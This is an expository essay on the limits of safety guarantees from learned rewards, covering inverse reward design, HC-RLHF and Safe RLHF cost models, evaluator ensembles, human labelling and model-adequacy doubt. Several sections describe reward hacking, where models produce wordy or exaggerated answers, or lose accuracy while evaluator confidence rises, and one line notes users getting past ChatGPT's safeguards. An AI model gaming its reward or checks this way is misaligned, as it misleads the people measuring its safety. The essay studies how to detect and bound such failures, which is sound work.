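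The error can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a hoist lifts a patient with a roughness of 0.1, two nurses together with 0.3, one careful nurse with 0.7 and one hurried nurse with 0.9. A nurse who is alone at night, with the hoist out of order, can choose only between 0.7 and 0.9, and chooses 0.7. The robot starts with even odds on two rewards, one equal to minus the roughness and the other equal to the roughness, and uses β = 5. If its calculation includes only the nurse's two real options, the probability that the nurse dislikes roughness is 73 per cent. If it includes all four lifts, the probability falls to 12 per cent. If it also leaves out the hurried lift, the nurse appears to have chosen the roughest lift available, and the probability is only 4 per cent.

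Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available, and the robot inferred the reward using a different set of routes. The table shows how much more the robot lost on average than it would have if it had known the person's real options. A negative number means the error happened to help.

| Robot's error | Person had the best route? | Average extra loss | Usual effect on confidence |
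|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| Adds unavailable options | No | 0.23 | Too low |
| Does both | No | 2.06 | Mixed |

The median extra loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. A few disastrous cases account for the average in the last row, the worst with an extra loss of 24.7. In those cases, as with the nurse at night, the person's route was the worst one the robot considered possible, so the robot concluded the opposite of the truth.

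The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets between person and robot reverses the sign of the extra loss, provided the person would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the swap is equally likely to go either way, the extra loss averages exactly zero. This is less reassuring for a safety bound than for average performance. Leaving out real options tends to make the posterior too narrow, which can make a bound false, and an overly cautious bound in another hospital does not make up for a false one.

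The paper suggests assuming a large set of options when in doubt, since this makes the disastrous combination less likely. But its sets were mostly random, and a large set can still mislead. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's assumed set also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The extra loss was 0.67.

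### Caution in unfamiliar situations

Designers can also overlook something when they write a reward by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt paths on its way to a target. It later meets lava, for which she never chose a sensible weight. The proposed remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants in the environment she had in mind:

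P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·μ)

Here μ holds the feature counts that a robot would accumulate in the training environment if it followed the written reward. The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes, and the weight on lava keeps its prior distribution. The robot then draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. Some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

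This worked in simulation when the robot had a feature for lava. In a harder test, it had only 50 raw measurements, whose typical values differed between types of terrain. Alice's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, and she had fitted the weights to examples of grass, dirt and target terrain. The robot still usually avoided the lava, because the lava's measurements were unlike those of any familiar terrain and the plausible rewards gave it different values.

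The results were much worse when the robot first sorted each patch of ground into grass, dirt or target and attached rewards to those labels. Lava had to receive one of the three labels, and the robot sometimes classified it as the target. The labels left out the information that would have shown the lava was unfamiliar. For the same reason, the tray robot might avoid vases if its features included raw camera measurements, but it could not if they included only time and spillage.

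Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each patch, a weighted sum of them probably couldn't describe what Alice wants. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because a reward is bad only in comparison with something. Using the average feature counts from training as the reference point worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps still allowed paths much like those in training.

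### Features learned from data

Neural networks can learn features that nobody thought to list, but the training data determine which ones they keep. Representing broken vases does not help a network reconstruct or predict recordings in which no vase breaks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) notes that unlabelled recordings do not specify which features a network should preserve. A bound like the one Brown and colleagues computed for Atari games would not reflect a missing feature, because it takes the learned features as given.

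A network may rely on the wrong features even when all the relevant ones are available. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons in which every feature behind the preferences was visible. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons about as accurately as those in the training data. But policies trained on them performed very poorly under the true reward, and the learned rewards scored these policies above policies trained on the true reward. A lower bound on the learned score would therefore have favoured the worse policy.

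Bobu, Peng and colleagues propose measuring how well a linear function of the robot's features reproduces the person's features, with a penalty for each extra feature. If the match is exact, every weighted sum of the person's features is also a weighted sum of the robot's, so realizability holds for linear rewards. Measuring the match requires information about the person's features, which recent methods try to get by asking the person.

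*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. From demonstrations, the robot can infer only the product of this β and the feature's weight, so it can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop from one who was too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account.

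In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward's performance improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected feature. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could detect which feature had been neglected. Low variation in a feature is also ambiguous, because it can mean that nobody could reach a vase or that everybody avoided it.

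The method also assumes that the neglected feature is already on a list of candidates. So does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same kind of detection to choose comparisons for people to judge. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets a person add to the list. After watching the robot, the person might type "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model adds a feature for laptops, extends it to other electronics and removes features that seem irrelevant. Across seven simulated navigation problems, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

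Such a correction would help the tray robot once somebody has noticed the vases. But the method relies on a language model's common sense and fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also returns only one edited list of features, so a posterior over the weights on that list doesn't account for the chance that the language model chose the wrong features.

### Larger networks and wider bounds

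A large enough network can represent almost any function of the robot's observations, but this helps only if those observations contain the relevant information. A camera may show a vase, for example, but no network can recover a patient's pain from a record of joint angles.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine another limit, which arises when a single reward has to fit many people's comparisons. They split the error in its predictions into two parts. The first comes from information that the features leave out, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The second comes from disagreements that no single reward can reproduce, such as the cycle among the three nurses. Richer features reveal more of these disagreements. The cycle, for example, does not appear if two of the three lifts have the same features.

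In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. If each larger representation contains the smaller ones, the best possible fit cannot get worse as features are added, because the reward need not use them. A minimum at an intermediate size must therefore come from the fitting process, for example because there is too little data. Engineers face that limitation in practice, but these results do not prove that small feature lists are better.

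For a safety bound, the bigger problem with a large class of rewards is ambiguity. A network that can represent both "avoid walls" and "avoid vases" can fit the carers' behaviour with either. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out that an expressive class also makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some reward in it will explain almost any single demonstration. They expect that only a large and varied set of demonstrations would expose the error.

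A bound that accounts for this ambiguity has to be wider. Abbeel and Ng's bound, with δ = 0.05, requires about 1,100 times as many demonstrations for 4,096 features as for eight. A credible bound also grows when the demonstrations don't cover the added features. Suppose the tray robot's list gains 100 quantities that never varied during teaching. Their weights have independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and a standard deviation of one minute. If the robot's policy changes each quantity by 0.2, the 95 per cent bound on the shortfall rises from 0 to 3.3 minutes. With 10,000 such quantities, it rises to 33 minutes. The designer could bring it back to 3.3 by making the prior on each weight ten times narrower, but the carers' demonstrations provide no evidence for doing so.

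## Safety tests scored by a learned measure of harm

Engineers can avoid very wide bounds by replacing the posterior over rewards with a single network that scores how harmful an answer is, then running the Seldonian test on its scores. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, using a method they call HC-RLHF. They prove that it returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, where "unsafe" means that the model's average harm score from the network is too high.

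### The constraint, the test and the theorem

HC-RLHF extends a method that Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Safe RLHF* (2023). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's preferences. In both methods, people compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness comparisons are used to train a reward model, and the harm comparisons are used to train a cost model, C.

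Like other Seldonian algorithms, HC-RLHF keeps some of its data, here prompts, for the final test. It uses the rest to train the language model to earn as much reward as possible while meeting the constraint

(mean cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

The user picks the threshold τ, which is zero or negative. The multiplier K makes the constraint stricter than the final test, so a model that meets the constraint will probably pass the test. K is larger when the training batches or the test set is small. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version.

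In the test, the trained model answers m new prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the mean cost:

U = (mean score) + t × (standard deviation) / √m

Here t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. The model passes if U is at or below zero. Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, which makes t about 1.28. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, a model passes when its mean score is about −0.1 or lower.

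The theorem states that the returned model's mean cost is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ. An unsafe model can pass only if the upper bound U is below its true mean cost, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. The algorithm should subtract τ from the scores before testing them, but as printed it does not, so the test matches the theorem only when τ is zero.

The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that their average is normally distributed. With 4,000 scores, the average is usually close to normally distributed, and Chittepu and colleagues show that Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption if the scores have known limits. They also assume that users' prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

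None of these assumptions concerns harm. If C counted the commas in an answer, the same proof would limit the average number of commas. To conclude that the model is safe, a reader also has to assume that a low learned cost means little harm, which the theorem does not support.

Like the earlier bounds on average return, a limit on average cost allows rare disasters, even with a perfect cost model. If 99 per cent of answers cost −1 and 1 per cent cost +10, the mean is −0.89 and the language model passes. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every answer, but replaced it with a limit on the average because the stricter version was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

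### Where zero lies

The test compares the mean cost with zero. But comparisons between answers do not determine where zero is, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in cost between two answers to the same prompt.

Adding any function of the prompt, h(x), to the cost of every answer changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the quantity that training minimises, because h(x) cancels when one cost is subtracted from the other. For example, two answers to the same prompt might have costs of 3 and 1, or of −2 and −4. In both cases the model predicts that people will judge the first answer more harmful 88 per cent of the time, but both costs are above zero in the first case and below zero in the second.

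Adding h(x) shifts the mean cost by the average of h over the prompts. If h is −5 everywhere, every language model's mean cost falls by 5, and some models that failed the test will pass. The comparisons fit every h equally well, however many are collected, so the h that training produces depends on details such as the network's starting weights.

The difference between two language models' costs on the same prompts does not have this problem, because h(x) cancels there too. An engineer could therefore test whether a new model has a lower mean cost than the current one. The result would still be about learned cost, but the comparisons would provide evidence about it.

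Safe RLHF fixed the zero with a second kind of human judgement. Annotators labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Writing s = +1 for a harmful answer and s = −1 for a safe one, Dai and colleagues added this term to the training loss for each answer:

−log σ(s × C(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The term is small when harmful answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. Dai and colleagues interpret it as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful. Adding h(x) now changes the loss, because it moves answers across this boundary. A cost of zero now means that, according to the model, annotators are equally likely to call the answer safe or harmful.

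Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out and used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, saying that the terms artificially inflate the harm scores of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones. The terms do stretch the scores, but without them or some other source of absolute judgements, a threshold of zero has no fixed meaning.

### What the experiments measured

To check the theorem, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small language model with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training examples drawn by bootstrap resampling. They then estimated each returned model's mean cost on a large held-out data set and found no failures.

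If the trials were independent, 0 failures in 30 would give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, just under the promised 10 per cent. But bootstrap trials reuse the same records, so they provide less evidence than 30 fresh data sets would. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show how well the test rejects bad candidates. The experiment also used the learned cost model to define failure, so the result would have been the same if that model had left out an entire category of harm.

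A second experiment used a larger model, 4,000 test prompts and five thresholds, with one run per threshold. The table shows whether the mean learned cost was at or below the threshold.

| Threshold τ | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | Yes | Yes |
| −7 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 | No | Yes |
| −12 | No | Yes |

HC-RLHF lowered the learned cost as far as the user asked, at least in these single runs. Both methods used the same cost model, which was trained without the safety labels, so a mean cost of −12 does not show how far the answers are from being harmful.

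The comparisons by another AI model are more informative because they do not depend on the learned cost. The paper calls this judge GPT-4, but its appendix identifies it as gpt-4o-mini. On 100 new prompts, the judge rated the HC-RLHF version of LLaMA3.2-3B less harmful than the Safe RLHF version 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two versions were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The judge rated the HC-RLHF version more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times. These results suggest that HC-RLHF improved the answers, but they do not show how often the answers are harmful.

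In Dai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45 per cent after three rounds of Safe RLHF. The study's combined cost model classified answers as safe or harmful with 85.8 per cent accuracy. If its error rate were the same for safe and harmful answers, it would flag about 16 per cent of the final model's answers as harmful, over six times the crowdworkers' rate.

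### Measured harm and true harm

Any such test can be related to what people care about by splitting true harm into two parts:

true harm = measured harm + (true harm − measured harm)

The t-test limits only the first part. The second is the measure's error.

Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of a model's answers, and engineers have checked so many answers that this rate is practically exact. They also know that the detector wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of harmless answers. If it catches a share s of harmful answers, then

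share of harmful answers = (0.01 − 0.002) / (s − 0.002)

| Harmful answers that the detector catches | True harm | Measure's error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | −0.1 points |
| 50% | 1.6% | +0.6 points |
| 10% | 8.2% | +7.2 points |

The detector flags answers equally often in all three rows. To find out which row applies, someone has to identify harmful answers that the detector missed.

Before using a detector or cost model, engineers usually check it on answers from an earlier language model. Suppose the earlier model gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000, and the detector catches 50 of them. Training then penalises flagged answers until harmless ones have replaced 45 of those 50. The new model still gives 55 harmful answers in 1,000, and the detector catches 5 of them, or 9 per cent. An engineer who still assumes that it catches half would double those 5 and estimate 10 harmful answers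 in 1,000, when there are 55.

In this example, training removed the harmful answers that the detector could identify and left the others. The detector did not change, and the model did not learn any new kind of harm.

### Why training enlarges the error

Training can also make overlooked harm more common, because it favours answers that the scoring model overrates. HC-RLHF uses a single cost model and has no distribution over its possible errors, so the argument that selecting answers by score leaves a correct Bayesian posterior correct does not apply to it.

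The penalty for straying from the earlier model slows this process. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as an exponential tilt, in which the probability of each answer grows exponentially with its score, at a rate that depends on the penalty. Chittepu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1. At that weight, fully optimising a fixed score makes an answer overrated by 1 point about 22,000 (e^10) times too probable relative to correctly scored answers. Gans proves that RLHF can amplify errors in a learned reward that is misaligned with true quality.

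*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) examines when a small error in a learned reward ensures a small policy loss. It measures the error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. It scales policy loss from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The paper uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for a large loss despite a small error.

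The positive half of the result is that a small enough error does ensure a small loss, provided the data give every possible action some probability in every state. As Lukas, one of the paper's authors, explains in a summary on the forum LessWrong, the loss stays below L if

error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of policy values / range of rewards) × p_min × L

where p_min is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. This limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The factors before p_min come to at most 0.71. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a billion and L is 0.1, the average error must be below 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reward range. Language models can produce so many different answers that the rarest one is far less likely than that.

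The negative half concerns which data are safe when the error is fixed, say at 1 per cent. Suppose a bad policy uses only answers that make up 0.1 per cent of the data. A learned reward could give these answers the highest possible score and be right everywhere else. Its average error would be at most 0.1 per cent, yet the bad policy would look at least as good as any other.

Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are probably so rare in the training data that a reward model could rate them highly with almost no effect on its test error. Adding them to the data would leave other styles uncovered. If there are 100 bad policies, no two of which ever produce the same answer, then the answers from at least one of them make up no more than 1 per cent of the data, whatever the data are. The paper proves that in that case no data distribution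 is safe with an allowed error of 1 per cent.

A penalty for moving away from the earlier model does not remove the problem. For standard RLHF, the paper proves that a mismatch remains possible if every prompt has some bad answer that the earlier model gives a low enough probability.

These are worst-case results. They show that a harmful reward model with low test error exists, but not that training is likely to find it. Similarly, a demonstrator can be designed to defeat a nearly correct model of human choice. Lukas expects neural networks to do better than the worst case and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The results still rule out a common argument for a safety guarantee, that a reward model's high accuracy on held-out comparisons is enough to justify trusting the scores it gives to a model trained on those scores.

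### Evaluators that share their mistakes

The mismatch also occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues describe models that learned to write repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that scored well with the reward model but badly with people. A natural defence is to average several evaluators, so that an answer has to mislead all of them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average confidence of four language models, including the one in training, that a solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average confidence kept rising. A lower bound on that average would therefore have risen too.

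Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why averaging evaluators' scores only partly reduces error. Each evaluator's error has a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and averaging reduces only the second. If each evaluator's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five evaluators has an error variance of 0.6, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 0.5. In a test with real reward models, four of them were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

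Disagreement between evaluators, which engineers sometimes treat as a warning, measures only the errors that the evaluators do not share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be determined from the scores alone. If all evaluators overrate an answer by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the answer really were 2 points better. The undetermined zero is a similar problem, but the shared error can differ between answers to the same prompt, so it can change which answer scores highest.

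Suppose a system picks the answer with the highest average score out of N, and the error in each average has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The expected error of the chosen answer is then at most √(2v ln N). This limit rises slowly but without bound as N grows. With v = 1, it is 2.1 for ten answers and 3.7 for 1,000.

In another experiment, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10 per cent. Averaging all five models' scores selected correct answers slightly more often than using one model, and overstated answer quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better at selecting correct answers than a plain average.

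A second AI judge is not necessarily a good check on the first, either. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, which are closer to the cases where people worry about harm.

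### Labelling the new model's answers

The most direct fix is to have people label a random sample of the trained model's answers. If they find nothing harmful in 299 answers, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the harmful share is 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 answers with none harmful. This bound does not depend on a cost model, and because the labels come after training, it covers any harm that training encouraged.

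A learned measure can make the labels go further. In prediction-powered inference, a detector checks a large number of answers and people label a random sample of them. The estimate is

(share flagged among all answers) + (average of human label − flag in the sample)

where labels and flags are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. This is the earlier split of true harm, with an estimate in place of the unknown second part. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that such an estimate is right on average for samples of any size, however bad the detector is.

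In the flagging example, 1,000 labels would usually distinguish the last two rows of the table. The 95 per cent upper bound would typically be about 2.1 per cent if the detector catches half of the harmful answers, and 9.5 per cent if it catches a tenth. With the same labels but no detector, the bounds would be about 2.3 and 9.6 per cent. Most of the information comes from the labels, and a detector that misses most harm adds very little.

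*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different correction. It separately estimates how often an AI judge is right about good answers and about bad ones, then applies the formula from the flagging example. Its confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, this interval contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, while an interval based on the raw judgements almost never did.

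Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the share of good answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the answers being evaluated. Their method works despite this difference, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. This makes it useful for reusing old labels, but training a model against a detector changes the detector's error rates. In the earlier example, the share of harmful answers the detector caught fell from 50 to 9 per cent. After such training, both methods need labels from the new model's own answers.

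A judge can also be accurate but of little help. If 1 per cent of answers are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is right 99 per cent of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared estimating a language model's accuracy from human labels alone with estimating it from an AI judge corrected using human labels. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only six of 56 model-judge pairs, even under favourable assumptions, and by about 30 per cent at best. On a benchmark with images, it never did. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven AI judges improved on human labels alone in comparisons of chatbot answers, although one did on an easier benchmark.

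A learned score can still help decide which answers people should label. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, labelled a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the stated confidence is badly wrong. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. For harm, the groups could be ranges of learned cost. People would have to label answers from the low-cost group too, because reviewing only flagged answers can reveal false alarms but not the harm that the score missed.

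An engineer could use this estimate instead of the learned cost in HC-RLHF's final test, which would then limit the share of answers that people label harmful. As in any Seldonian test, each candidate needs new labels. Even with new labels, the chance of passing an unsafe model grows with the number tested. If an engineer tests ten unsafe models at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Testing each at 0.5 per cent keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent, but takes more labels.

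### What the guarantee still assumes about the labellers

The repaired guarantee limits how often people call an answer harmful. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, and assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. In Dai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety 66.5 per cent of the time. People can reasonably disagree about whether an insult or a piece of medical advice is harmful. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining their judgements into one label, and the share of answers counted as harmful depends on that rule.

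Labellers can also miss harm, so the formula from the flagging example applies to them too. Suppose they call 2 per cent of all answers harmful, wrongly including 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The true share of harmful answers is 1.3 per cent if they catch 80 per cent of them, and 5.3 per cent if they catch 20 per cent. A second labeller helps if the two labellers' mistakes are independent, for example because they get tired at different times. If none of the labellers can recognise a security flaw in a piece of code, they will all call it safe, and their agreement will make the label look reliable.

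Training may make such shared mistakes more common. The cost model learned from human comparisons, so it probably misses much of the harm that people miss. A language model trained against it will tend to keep that harm, and labellers may catch a smaller share of the new model's harmful answers than of the old one's. To check this, engineers can give a random subset of the labelled answers to people with more expertise, time or better tools. For example, a programmer can run the code, and a pharmacist can look up the dose. The engineers can then use these experts' judgements to correct the ordinary labels in the same way as the detector's flags. The corrected guarantee depends on what the experts can recognise.

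## Doubt about the model, and certificates that rest on one

Experts who correct ordinary labels make mistakes too, and engineers can never check every assumption behind a guarantee. A hospital that wants a single figure for its risk has to combine the robot maker's calculated probability with its own doubt about the maker's model.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, did this for catastrophes that scientists consider extremely unlikely. They point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability has a second term. For a safety bound, where "failure" means that the loss exceeds the bound, it is

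P(failure) = P(failure | model adequate) × P(model adequate) + P(failure | model not adequate) × P(model not adequate)

Suppose the maker calculates a 1 per cent chance of failure, and the hospital's engineers are 90 per cent sure that the model is adequate. If an inadequate model always led to failure, the total chance of failure would be 0.01 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1, or 10.9 per cent. If it led to failure a fifth of the time, the total would be 2.9 per cent.

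| Calculated chance of failure | Total if an inadequate model always fails | Total if it fails a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| One in a million | 10.0% | 2.0% |

Drawing more posterior samples or proving a sharper theorem reduces only the first term. With 90 per cent trust in the model, tightening the certified failure bound from 1 per cent to one in a million lowers the ceiling by less than one percentage point. Raising trust to 95 per cent, with the bound still at 1 per cent, lowers the ceiling from 10.9 to about 6 per cent.

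Ord and colleagues worked with much smaller probabilities. If the calculated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million. They add that such doubt hardly matters when the calculated probability is moderately high, since it might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. That is true if arguments seldom fail, but models of human choice fail much more often, so the risk from a flawed model can exceed even a 5 per cent bound.

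Their main example comes from physics. One analysis of the RHIC particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw, over a million times the calculated risk. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although we could not have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

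*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even smaller figure. Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure that an argument is sound, so the total risk depends almost entirely on the second term.

Doubt about the model can also lower the estimated probability of failure. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that when the calculated probability is tiny, almost any alternative is higher. That reply is weaker for a 5 per cent bound, because some wrong models are too cautious. An engineer might assume, for example, that nurses making a simple choice between two lifts are less reliable than they are. If the failure rate under an inadequate model were only 2 per cent, the total in the first row of the table would be 4.7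 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent bound.

### What counts as adequate

No model of human choice is exactly true. If "adequate" meant "true", the probability that a model is adequate would be zero, and the formula would reduce to the chance of failure under a false model. Ord and colleagues therefore call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features at the precision the task requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for electron orbitals. Similarly, a learned reward may be adequate for choosing the better of two lifts but not for putting an upper limit on how much worse the other is.

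To get a bound, engineers could call the model adequate if the real chance of failure is no higher than the maker's 1 per cent. The first term is then correct by definition, and they only have to justify the 90 per cent. They could also allow a real chance of up to 2 per cent, which is guaranteed if the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the real one is at most 0.01. More models meet this looser standard, and if the engineers are therefore 97 per cent sure that theirs does, the ceiling falls from 10.9 to 4.9 per cent. Both ceilings are valid if the engineers' probabilities are consistent, so they can use the lower one.

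The engineers have no long record of similar models from which to calculate the 90 per cent, so the figure is a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such judgements, arguing that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative assessments, but that there is no alternative to using them when a choice can't be avoided. For example, a hospital has to decide whether the robot or a nurse will lift the next patient, even if it refuses to estimate the probability.

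The chance of failure under an inadequate model is even harder to judge. It depends partly on how the robot uses the learned reward. A robot that stays close to the nurses' movements probably can't do much worse than they do, even if its reward is badly wrong. A robot that searches widely for high-scoring movements is more likely to find ones that the reward overrates.

The 90 per cent figure is itself open to doubt, and so is any estimate of that doubt. Ord and colleagues concede that no argument can fully account for its own possible flaws, because that would take another argument at a higher level. An engineer can still use the formula despite this regress. If the engineer can't decide whether the model has a 90 or a 60 per cent chance of being adequate, and considers both figures equally plausible, putting their average of 75 per cent into the formula gives a ceiling of 25.8 per cent.

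Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million. Further doubt would change the number again, but somebody eventually has to make a judgement and defend it.

### Averaging over models and testing them

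A Bayesian can bring some of this doubt into the calculation by listing several models, M₁ to M_K, and weighting each by its posterior probability:

P(failure | D) = Σ_k P(failure | M_k, D) P(M_k | D)

In the first ward example, two slow lifts gave a 95 per cent probability that gentleness matters most if β is 5, and 65 per cent if β is 1. Suppose the engineer starts with even odds on these two values. The two lifts raise the probability that β is 5 to 58 per cent, because consistent choices suggest a reliable nurse. The weighted average is then 82 per cent, which reflects the engineer's doubt about β better than 95 per cent does.

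Averaging still leaves no room for a model that nobody listed, however. Adding more values of β would not reveal that shoulder support matters.

Gelman and Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), object to treating posterior probabilities as the final judgment on models that everyone knows are false. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model, comparing them with the real data, and changing the model when the two differ in ways that matter. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test, including a check like this one, supports a claim only if a false claim would probably have failed it.

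Her condition can be combined with the decomposition. Suppose a check rejects 5 per cent of adequate models and 80 per cent of inadequate ones. If the model passes, the probability that it is inadequate falls from 10 to 2.3 per cent, and the ceiling falls from 10.9 to 3.3 per cent. If the check rejects only 5 per cent of inadequate models, the same rate as for adequate ones, a pass leaves both figures unchanged. When the engineer assumed the wrong β, predicting the nurses' next choices was an equally uninformative check, because the wrong reward predicted those choices perfectly.

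### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to provide certificates with openly stated models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals with three components. A world model predicts how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces, relative to the world model, either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

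For the robot, the world model might describe the patient's body, the sling and the motors. The specification might allow the force on a shoulder to exceed a safe limit in at most one lift in 10,000. Doctors can read and dispute that requirement, which they can't easily do with the weights of a neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss serious faults. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since helped reduce the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

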